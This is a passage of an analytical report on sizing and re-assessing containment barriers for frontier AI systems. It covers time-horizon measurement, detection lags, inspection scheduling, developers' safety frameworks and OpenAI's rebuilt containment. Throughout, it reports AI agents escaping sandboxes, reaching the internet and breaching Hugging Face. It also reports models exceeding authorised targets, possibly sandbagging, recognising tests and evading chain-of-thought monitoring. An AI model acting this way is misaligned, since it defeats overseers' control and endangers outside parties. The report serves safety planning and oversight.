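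| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 3% | 15% |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | over 6% | over 36% |

On the Weibull curve, the barrier would have to take a skilled human about 600 hours if the horizon is 11.3 hours, about 3,700 hours if it is 71 hours, and more than 14,000 hours if it is over 270 hours. The longest barrier time is at least 24 times the shortest, which equals about a year and a half of growth at a doubling time of four months.

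METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. But this leaves out some of the most relevant evidence for containment, because exploiting a bug in a test environment is similar to what a sandbox has to prevent. The 270-hour value is probably too high, though, since a shortcut may take much less skill than the task it avoids. An assessor would do better to treat each exploit as a separate task and estimate how long a skilled human would need to find it.

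METR has since made its test harder by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks ten times as long as the old ones would keep the test useful for only about another year.

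Models did poorly on the new tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the results useful. This is only slightly reassuring for containment, because Newsroom America notes that training has produced the largest gains where a computer can check the answer, and an agent trying to reach the internet can usually tell at once whether it has succeeded.

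### Why warnings come late

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it does not measure every model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no published time horizon. Gaps in the tests can delay a warning for much longer.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay. They put all dangerous capabilities on one scale, from mild to severe. Each level has a detection rate, which is higher where evaluators have better tests. The tests never report a capability that the system lacks, and the evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate. If the detection rate is a constant k, the true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, then once the system has passed the threshold,

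chance that evaluators have noticed = 1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

This formula is the same as the one for a breach at a constant hazard rate, with capability in place of time. At each level beyond the threshold, the evaluators get another chance to notice that the system has crossed it. Their estimate trails the true level by about 1/k on average.

In the paper's invented example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems gain one level per period. With a detection rate of about 2, evaluators notice that a system has crossed the threshold after half a period on average. At a quarter of that rate, they take 1.5 periods on average, and there is a just under 10 per cent chance that they never notice.

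The results get much worse if evaluators lack tests for the most dangerous levels. When the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing is about 10 per cent in the better-tested case and 40 per cent in the less-tested one. The average delay in the less-tested case drops from 1.5 periods to 1.27, because it leaves out the crossings that nobody notices. An organisation that judged its tests by how quickly they had raised past alarms could overlook missed crossings in the same way.

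Putting all the effort into tests above the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a version with few tests below level 6, the average delay grows by about one period, and evaluators have little idea how close a system is to the threshold until it has crossed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between severe capabilities and those just around the current estimate. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, also advise testing at the threshold and within a margin of it. They want experts to agree beforehand on what counts as crossing it, to avoid arguing about it after the results are in.

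Bova and colleagues list several things that weaken or delay detection. Competition draws money away from testing, and faster progress leaves less time to build new tests. Dangerous capability may also jump after a long period of little change. Even a prompt warning does little good if people under deadline pressure dismiss it as a false alarm, or miss its significance, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face incident.

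If one level on the scale were one doubling of the time horizon, a detection rate of 0.5 would leave the estimate two doublings behind, so the margin would need an extra factor of 4. The model may still underestimate the lag, because it treats tests at different levels as independent. If they all use the same weak scaffold, they may all miss the same capability.

### Choosing how to read the results

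The way evaluators analyse their results can add another delay. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, a short paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, simulated this for a threshold of 2²⁰ seconds of human work, about 12 days of non-stop effort:

1. Bova extended METR's earlier trend, in which horizons double about every seven months, from 2025 to 2030 and simulated an AI system every three months.
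2. From METR's data he estimated that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run.
3. He defined a complete evaluation as one with tasks from those the system completes 90 per cent of the time to those it completes 10 per cent of the time.
4. He then cut the budget, dropped the hardest tasks first, and simulated the system's attempts at the rest.

Bova compared two estimators, or methods of turning test results into a measure of capability. One fits a logistic curve and reads off the time horizon. The other adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, which extends the usual practice of reporting a percentage score. Bova set the two thresholds to correspond to the same capability.

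The logistic estimator detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely not to detect it before 2030 at all, presumably in part because a system cannot earn points for hard tasks that are no longer in the test.

But the logistic estimator had an advantage because Bova generated the simulated results from a logistic curve. The simulated systems also never cheated or underperformed on purpose. METR fitted a logistic curve to real results for GPT-5.6 Sol and got values from 11 to over 270 hours. The simulation supports recording how hard each task is instead of reporting a single percentage, but it does not show that a fitted curve can make up for missing hard tasks.

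### Systems that recognise a test

A system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's capabilities and safety, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without showing it.

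The evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, is weaker than the evidence that they recognise tests. thezvi suspects sandbagging because GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biological tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Sandbagging could explain this, but two different sets of tests can also disagree for ordinary reasons.

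Evaluation awareness can also distort measurements of how often a system tries to get past a barrier. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model may be better behaved, but a model that recognised the test could get the same score.

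In June, METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR said that if later models misbehaved much less, it could become more concerned that they had learned to evade detection. The system card that thezvi quotes gives this concern some support, because GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests.

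For containment, a system hiding its capability in tests is worse than other sources of measurement error, because the resulting error could be largest in the systems most likely to attempt a breach. Poor tools lower the scores of harmless and dangerous systems alike, but a system that hides its hacking skill in a test may well use it later against a barrier that its developer sized from the false result. More testing will not correct the error if the system also recognises the new tests. Systems probably get better at recognising tests as their general capability grows, so the error could grow just as they become better able to breach the barrier.

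One proposed remedy is to train the model further on the tested skill so that it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known types of vulnerability, where humans can supply examples. It would not work for types that only the model has discovered.

A system can also mistake the real world for a test, as apparently happened in Irregular's exercise. So a developer cannot make containment safer simply by convincing the system that everything around it is simulated.

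### From a test result to a range

An assessor can allow for these errors by giving each one a low, middle and high value and calculating the hazard rate for each case. Suppose the test result, taken at face value, implies 100 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which gives a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. Each factor in the table below multiplies the tested time horizon. The first two rows draw on METR's published uncertainties, the elicitation gap is a guess, and the values for growth since the test assume a delay of one, two or four months and a doubling time of four months.

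| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Curve fitting and noisy human times | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Elicitation gap | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Growth since the test | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Combined factor | 0.3 | 2.3 | 40 |
| Hazard rate per year, logistic curve | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Hazard rate per year, Weibull curve | below 0.001% | 20% | 21 breaches a year |

The range on the Weibull curve is so wide that 1 per cent is almost meaningless as a single estimate. If the assessor assigns 80 per cent probability to the middle case and 10 per cent to each of the other two, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 2 per cent on the logistic curve and 24 per cent on the Weibull curve. The unlikely high case accounts for a large share of both figures.

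Multiplying all the high values together gives a pessimistic estimate. An assessor could instead draw each factor at random many times and look at the distribution of the results, but that assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be. For example, a testing team with too little time will probably choose worse tools and have fewer hard tasks.

The table has no row for evaluation awareness, because the tested horizon is not a useful starting point if a system hides its skill. The assessor can instead follow METR's approach to GPT-5.6 Sol and look at the long-term trend and other benchmarks. If these suggest a longer horizon than the test did, the assessor should use the longer one. This would not reveal a system that is far ahead of the trend and hides its skill on every test, but it would keep one suspiciously low score from justifying a weaker barrier.

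The required barrier strength is less uncertain than the hazard rate because, like the growth margin, it is the same for every curve. To bring the hazard rate back to 1 per cent a year, the barrier must take a skilled human 2.3 times as long to get past in the middle case and 40 times as long in the high case. The margin for later growth is additional.

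## When to re-assess the barrier

The growth margin depends on how long a barrier has to last until the next re-assessment, which is a new judgement of whether the barrier is adequate for the current system. The earlier margin examples assumed intervals of one, three or six months. Maintenance engineers have a method for choosing the interval, developed for equipment such as safety valves, whose failure can go unnoticed until the next check.

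### Spacing checks by hazard

In 1972, Munford and Shahani proposed spacing checks so that the chance of failure between consecutive checks is always the same. As equipment wears out, its hazard rate rises, so the checks have to come closer together.

Let S(t) be the chance that the equipment still works at time t, and p the chance of failure that the engineer allows per interval. If the checks take place at times t₁, t₂ and so on, then

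S(t_k) = (1 − p)^k

Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), every interval contains the same cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p). In *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, Munford (1976) therefore calls these constant hazard policies. He assumes that a check takes no time, does no harm and always reveals the equipment's true state.

Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, tried the rule on an invented part with an average life of 200 days. Each check costs 20, and each day of undetected failure costs 1. The rule schedules the first check on day 131 and the next four at intervals of 75, 67, 63 and 60 days. Its expected cost is 0.3 per cent above the optimum, which has to be computed by trial and error. *Comparison of inspection policies* (1989) also reports no significant difference from the optimum for parts with Weibull lifetimes.

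Kaio and Osaki prefer their own rule, in which the frequency of checks rises with the square root of the hazard rate. If the hazard rate quadruples, checks become twice as frequent under their rule and four times as frequent under Munford and Shahani's. Kaio and Osaki's rule suits an owner who wants to keep the combined cost of checks and late discoveries low. Munford and Shahani's is more useful to a developer with a fixed limit on the risk of a breach.

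That developer also can't choose p by balancing costs as the maintenance engineers do. Kaio and Osaki's figures imply that the part has a 38 per cent chance of failing before each check, which is acceptable only if a late discovery does little harm. A breach can do damage long before anyone checks. A re-assessment should therefore find that a barrier has become too weak before anything gets through it, whereas a maintenance check finds a failure that has already happened.

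### The intervals for a growing hazard

Take the earlier example, in which the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every 7 months, so that λ₀ = 0.01 and g = 1.188 per year. Suppose the developer allows a cumulative hazard of 0.01 per interval, which is a chance of breach of just under 1 per cent. Setting H(t_k) equal to 0.01k and solving for the time in years gives

t_k = ln(1 + 0.01kg/λ₀) / g

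| Re-assessment | Months since the start | Months since the previous one | Hazard rate by then, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 17.7 | 2.3 | 5.8% |

The developer would carry out 28 re-assessments in three years, 20 of them in the third. If none led to a stronger barrier, the chance of a breach over the three years would still be 25 per cent, because the schedule only divides the risk into equal portions.

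Now suppose the developer restores the barrier to its original adequacy at each re-assessment, so that the hazard rate drops back to 1 per cent a year. The interval between re-assessments then stays at 7.9 months. Four re-assessments are enough for three years, and the chance of a breach over that period falls to about 4.4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if capability did not grow.

Restoring the barrier each time is demanding, however. If time horizons double every 4 months, they grow almost fourfold in 7.9 months, so each new barrier has to take a skilled human almost four times as long to get past as the previous one. By the fourth re-assessment, a barrier that started at 500 hours would have to reach about 120,000 hours. A developer who can't strengthen the barrier that quickly has to shorten the intervals, accept more risk or limit what the system does.

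The calculation also assumes that the stronger barrier is available immediately. With a lead time of five months, the developer must decide by month 2.9 to have the new barrier in service by month 7.9. If the test results take a month, the test has to start less than two months after the previous barrier went into service. A developer who waits until month 7.9 to decide will have reached a cumulative hazard of about 0.022 by the time the new barrier is ready, more than twice the allowance.

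The first interval depends more on the starting hazard rate than on how fast that rate grows. Published estimates have the hazard rate doubling every 5 to 17 months, and across that range the interval varies only from 7.1 to 9.8 months. By contrast, the interval is 16 months if the starting rate is 0.3 per cent a year and 3.4 months if it is 3 per cent. The starting rate is also harder to estimate than the growth rate, so a developer should probably rely more on the shape of the schedule than on its exact dates.

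Checks can also miss things. Kaio and Osaki worked out the best schedule for equipment with a constant hazard rate when each check has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a failure. The first check comes after 15.1 units of time and later ones every 13.4. The later intervals are shorter because the equipment may already have failed despite a good result. Capability tests can likewise miss what a system is able to do, so after a reassuring result the developer should wait less time before the next test than before the first.

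### Calendar dates and triggers

A fixed schedule is easy to follow, and its re-assessments can catch changes that nobody thought to look for. But its intervals are right only if capability grows smoothly with time, and a system's capability can jump when it gets a new checkpoint or tool.

Suppose that, the day after a re-assessment, a new checkpoint puts a system seven months ahead of the trend, as the April version of Claude Mythos Preview may have been. In the example, this immediately doubles the hazard rate, so the allowance of 0.01 lasts 4.7 months instead of 7.9. A developer who still waits 7.9 months to re-assess will use twice the allowance.

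The alternative to relying only on scheduled re-assessments is a trigger, which is an event or measurement that requires one sooner. Each source of capability growth needs its own trigger.

| Source of growth | Possible triggers | Does training compute change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | A set number of training steps, a set increase in compute, a new checkpoint | Yes |
| Tools and computing budget | A new tool or permission, a higher token limit | No |
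| Accumulated context | A session longer than any in the tests, shared memory above a set size, a first message between agents | No |

Developers have mostly used training compute to decide when to re-assess, because it is easy to measure and they plan it in advance. A compute trigger misses accumulated context, which leaves the weights unchanged. It also misses new tools, even though most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed added more capability than a fivefold increase in training compute would. If a developer re-assesses after every fourfold increase, a single new tool could therefore add more capability than that increase without triggering a re-assessment.

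Tool triggers are mainly an administrative problem. Someone has to approve each new permission before it takes effect, and the people responsible for the barrier have to be told about it. AISI's new requirement to justify internet access in each evaluation is one such trigger.

Context triggers are harder because no one makes a decision that could prompt a review. Developers could set them at the limits of what they have tested. If a developer has only tested the system in sessions of up to ten hours, a session that reaches ten hours is a reason to pause and re-assess the barrier. Software can count hours, tokens and messages. It should probably also pause the run automatically, because the message board in the Hugging Face incident grew so quickly that a review meeting the following week would have been too late.

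Triggers can also go off too easily. Staff who have to re-assess a barrier every few days will do it hastily or start ignoring the alerts. A reasonable compromise is to use a few triggers for large changes and a scheduled re-assessment to catch small changes that add up.

### The first policies

Since 2023, developers of the most capable models have published rules on when they will test those models. The early versions mostly based the timing on effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.

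Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including after every twofold increase in effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

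How often these rules lead to tests depends on how quickly effective compute grows. The two growth rates here are invented:

| Framework | Increase in effective compute between tests | Months between tests at tenfold growth a year | At hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 9.3 | 4.7 |

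The interval between assessments shortens automatically when capability growth speeds up, as Munford and Shahani's rule requires. All three rules could also apply to a model still in training. They were better designed in both respects than some later rules, but they could not account for accumulated context, and they covered new tools only through the general three-month checks or not at all.

Anthropic also specified a margin, designing its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. Growth between two tests could use up a factor of four, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. At tenfold growth a year, a factor of 1.5 lasts about two months. That is little time to strengthen security across a company, and Anthropic relied on a pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

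In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The extra time may allow more careful tests, and rushed tests tend to underestimate capability. But the change doubled the growth that could accumulate between tests, while capability was, if anything, growing faster.

### Current frameworks

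By December 2025, twelve developers had published such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of them have a rule on when or how often to evaluate. These rules can be compared with the theory on whether the interval between evaluations shortens when capability grows faster, and whether they cover a system that is still in training.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a third version in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models, as well as any internal-only models that it judges could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company,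 the power to request outside reviews of the reports.

A range of three to six months lets Anthropic report more often when progress is fast, but does not require it to. Outsiders also cannot tell from the published rule when a report would cover a model that is still in training and has not been deployed, even internally, because that depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the risk. Such a model can still act through tools, as OpenAI's agents did in May.

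The worked example allows a cumulative hazard of 0.01. Re-assessing every six months would stay within that limit if test results and barrier improvements were instant, since about 0.007 accumulates in that time. But if results take a month and strengthening the barrier takes five, a barrier without a growth margin would accumulate 0.019, or 0.012 with re-assessment every three months. If the hazard rate began to double twice as fast, the six-month schedule would let 0.041 accumulate. A fixed schedule therefore needs a growth margin that someone revises whenever the speed of growth changes.

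Google DeepMind moved away from fixed numbers in February 2025. It introduced alert thresholds, which are test results that indicate a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company said it might test more often, or change the thresholds, if progress suggested that its buffer was no longer adequate. Of the developers' rules discussed here, this is the closest to Munford and Shahani's, because it links the interval between tests to the speed of growth. Its weakness is that the company said only that it "might" make these changes, so an outsider could not show that it had broken the rule.

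Version 3.0, released in September 2025, extended the review of safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. This moves the review earlier, but it still doesn't cover checkpoints in training, which are not yet deployments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes High capability, which significantly increases existing risks, from Critical capability, which creates a new kind of threat. In the passages METR quotes, a High model needs safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. Only a Critical model needs full safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This requirement comes late for containment, because less capable models had already breached their containment during testing when OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says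 that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It contains several rules that bear on timing:

- OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models.
- It updates a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.
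- It may run lighter tests at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed.
- It reviews the whole framework at least every 12 months, taking changes in model capabilities into account.

The examples in the second rule cover two of the three sources of growth, since further training changes capability and an integration can give the model new tools. They don't cover a longer session or a larger shared memory, unless one of these leads to an incident first. A week-long session could perhaps count as a new use, but someone would have to notice it and classify it that way.

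OpenAI also treats a single test result as a lower bound on capability and says it applies "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule this out. This sensibly protects against errors in the test, but it is not a margin for growth, because it concerns what the model can do now rather than what it will be able to do in six months.

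The document mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. These cases are probably the most relevant to containment, but OpenAI does not set a testing interval for them.

### Legal duties

The rules on reports and trigger points follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they define. It suggests basing these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute and affordances, which include the tools a model can use. This list is better than those most developers have adopted. Training compute and affordances match the first two sources of growth, and a trigger based on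 inference compute would go off during a very long session. A trigger based on development stage would cover systems still in training.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that someone might circumvent. The first two correspond fairly well to the growth term and the elicitation gap in the earlier formula, and the third adds uncertainty about the strength of the barrier. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, so a signatory could comply with a factor of 2 or 20, provided it can justify the choice.

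Signatories must also define risk levels in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer who has described the next level can prepare the barrier for it in advance, which leaves less work to do during the lead time.

The timing of the lighter tests is flexible, but the developer must update reports on the most capable models every six months, however fast capability grows. OpenAI's document lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to another model or safer. The first exception makes sense only if the developer has checked for changes caused by tools and context as well as training.

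California's Senate Bill 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must review it at least once a year. They must also explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

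The law therefore covers some models before their release, which few earlier rules did. But it does not specify how often a developer must test a model or by how much a barrier must exceed the latest assessment. It is enforced mainly through penalties of up to $1 million for developers that break their own published frameworks. These penalties encourage developers to keep their commitments but may also lead them to write vague ones.

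| Rule | Does the interval shorten when growth quickens? | Does it cover systems in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute triggers of 2023 and 2024 | Yes, for growth from training | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Only if Anthropic chooses | Only internal use that Anthropic judges significantly riskier |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Possibly, at the company's discretion | Some internal deployments |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not the six-month date, but triggers can bring a test forward | In some cases |
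| EU Code of Practice | Not the six-month date, but triggers can bring a test forward | Yes, through trigger points |
| California's SB 53 | No interval for tests | Internal use |

### How specific the frameworks are

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The assessment covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3.

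SaferAI gave Anthropic's older policy 100 per cent for the frequency of its evaluations because it specified both a time interval and an increase in compute. Naver, a South Korean technology company, received 90 per cent for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less. These scores are compatible with METR's count of nine frameworks that deal with the subject, because METR recorded whether a framework contained such a rule and SaferAI scored how specific it was. Many developers evidently say they will test repeatedly without saying how often.

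Seven also scored 10 per cent or less on how they account for improvements after training, such as better tools. Microsoft, one of the two best, scored 50 per cent. It commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for gains from fine-tuning and tools, which compute triggers miss.

Stelling and colleagues also scored containment thresholds. They use "containment" for information security that keeps outsiders from stealing a model and keeps the model from copying itself out. Only the second is containment in the sense of limiting what a system can reach. A containment threshold states how strong this security must be at a given level of capability, so it is the closest thing in the frameworks to a design load.

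G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, with 90 per cent. Its framework requires security that makes it highly unlikely that even a state could steal the model. SaferAI helped write that framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so the top score deserves some caution. Google DeepMind and Meta each received 75 per cent, and most of the others received less than 50. OpenAI scored lowest, with 10 per cent, because it did not say what level of security would be sufficient.

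A separate score for security measures puts the developers in a considerably different order, with OpenAI at 40 per cent and Meta at 10. OpenAI described its barriers in some detail but did not state how much they have to withstand, while Meta stated the requirement but gave little detail about the barriers. A developer needs both pieces of information, because re-assessing a barrier means comparing its strength with the strength required.

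The frameworks are also weaker on re-testing safeguards than on re-testing models. The best score for monitoring whether safeguards still work is 43 per cent, and half the developers scored 10 per cent or less. The best score for evaluating capability is 64 per cent. Offshore engineers concentrate on the barrier, but an AI developer has to monitor both the safeguards and the model's capability.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written frameworks, so low scores do not prove that developers are careless. A company may do more or less than it promises. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it is adequate, so a developer could receive full marks for testing every six months even if its barriers become inadequate after four months.

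### Monitoring tied to named models

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a monitoring rule based on a model's capability instead of the date. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) requires monitoring of any reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools, including ordinary use inside the company.

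OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For a likely violation of an important security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

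Monitoring of this kind limits the damage when a re-assessment comes too late, but it does not replace re-assessment. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice suspicious activity on its network after its agents reached the internet. If both 30-minute targets hold, people would have to act within about an hour of the first detection. The targets still depend on the detectors recognising the activity and on staff pausing the run, which the on-call staff advised against in June.

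The rule meets the training test because it applies while the model is still learning. It also becomes stricter as capability grows. It requires monitoring during training and evaluation once a model reaches Sol's level, and whenever the model uses tools once it reaches Astra's. Staff can compare a new model with a named one more easily than they can judge whether it is "significantly more capable". But someone still has to decide when a new model has reached Sol's level, and a model in training can pass that level between two evaluations. A developer could avoid this problem by monitoring every training run that might reach Sol's level.

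With Astra, a capability finding served as a trigger during development. Before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and held back internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. In the earlier formula, this removes the remaining measurement delay from the schedule, because the stronger barrier no longer has to wait for a conclusive result. OpenAI later described an alignment evaluation that a model like Astra must pass before anyone in the company can use it.

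The named levels do not account for context. A model slightly below Sol's level falls outside the August rule, even if a thousand copies of it share what they learn for a week. Extending the monitoring to all such runs would add roughly 20 per cent to their inference compute, by OpenAI's estimate. It would take less compute to add a second condition that starts monitoring a weaker model only once its session or shared memory exceeds a set size.

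## Testing the barrier and updating the safety case

In a re-assessment, the developer tests the barrier, preferably with the strongest available model as the attacker, and then revises the argument that the barrier is adequate. The test shows how strong the barrier is today, and the developer has to explain in the argument why that is strong enough, for which system and until when.

OpenAI rebuilt its containment after the Hugging Face incident and reported on its progress between August and November 2026. Almost all the information about this work comes from the company, sometimes through news reports.

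### From hardening to offline training

On 18 August, OpenAI described a first round of hardening. The company required stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing access rights. It designed its network controls so that compromising a single workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. It was also preparing to have its own models attack these boundaries continuously. The work was unfinished, and many workloads had not yet moved to the new environment.

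On 20 September, 33 days later, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI attributes the escape to a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

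Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice suspicious activity, but the barrier had improved less. One configuration error apparently gave the model some access, even though the August design was meant to withstand that kind of single failure. The new controls may not have covered that run yet, or they may have had a gap.

The 18 minutes also end when the review begins, and a model can do a lot while someone reads an alert. OpenAI has built a central control that stops further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, but staff still need time to decide whether to give that order.

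During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its containment. It had reduced connections to the outside after July but kept some for supporting services such as logging. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of the weaknesses were unknown flaws in open-source software and others were errors in how OpenAI had configured its services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found, informed the software's maintainers and resumed training on 1 October.

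In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI also says that the agents in the exercise found no way to get online that would have been both easy and hidden from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some skill, or easy routes that a monitor would notice. Whether the containment is adequate therefore depends partly on the monitors. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found flaws that could have hidden agents' actions from it, and that in October they had still not verified OpenAI's repairs.

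That review is the main outside check on this part of OpenAI's account, but it predates most of the changes. Its public version is a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI had good reason to keep details of its weaknesses private, but without them outsiders cannot tell how hard the red-teaming agents tried or how many of the weaknesses were serious.

OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Agents still need something to browse, so OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents can use browsers and programming tools there without touching a live site.

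This is a sensible response to the test. If nearly every service with an outside connection had a weakness, the remaining services probably had weaknesses that the agents missed, and a more capable model might find them. Removing a service's outside connection deals with both its known and unknown weaknesses. The store of web pages then needs testing too, because every agent uses it and agents have already turned one shared service into a message board.

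Offline training also postpones part of the problem, because OpenAI's employees later use the same models with access to the internet, internal messages and code. A developer that has only observed a model offline knows less about what it will do online. OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but, as Engadget points out, it has not explained what those safeguards would be.

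### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. Staff could have stopped the attack if they had responded promptly.

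A replay uses real behaviour, so nobody has to invent what a misbehaving agent might do. But the people who built the new monitors already knew about the incident and were unlikely to keep a design that failed to catch it. The recorded agents also can't react, whereas a live agent that noticed restrictions on its access might change its approach or hide its reasoning.

An early alert might not have led to an early stop. In June, staff had let the run continue after an alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a suspicious run addresses this problem, but a replay tests only the software, so it cannot show whether staff would follow the rule.

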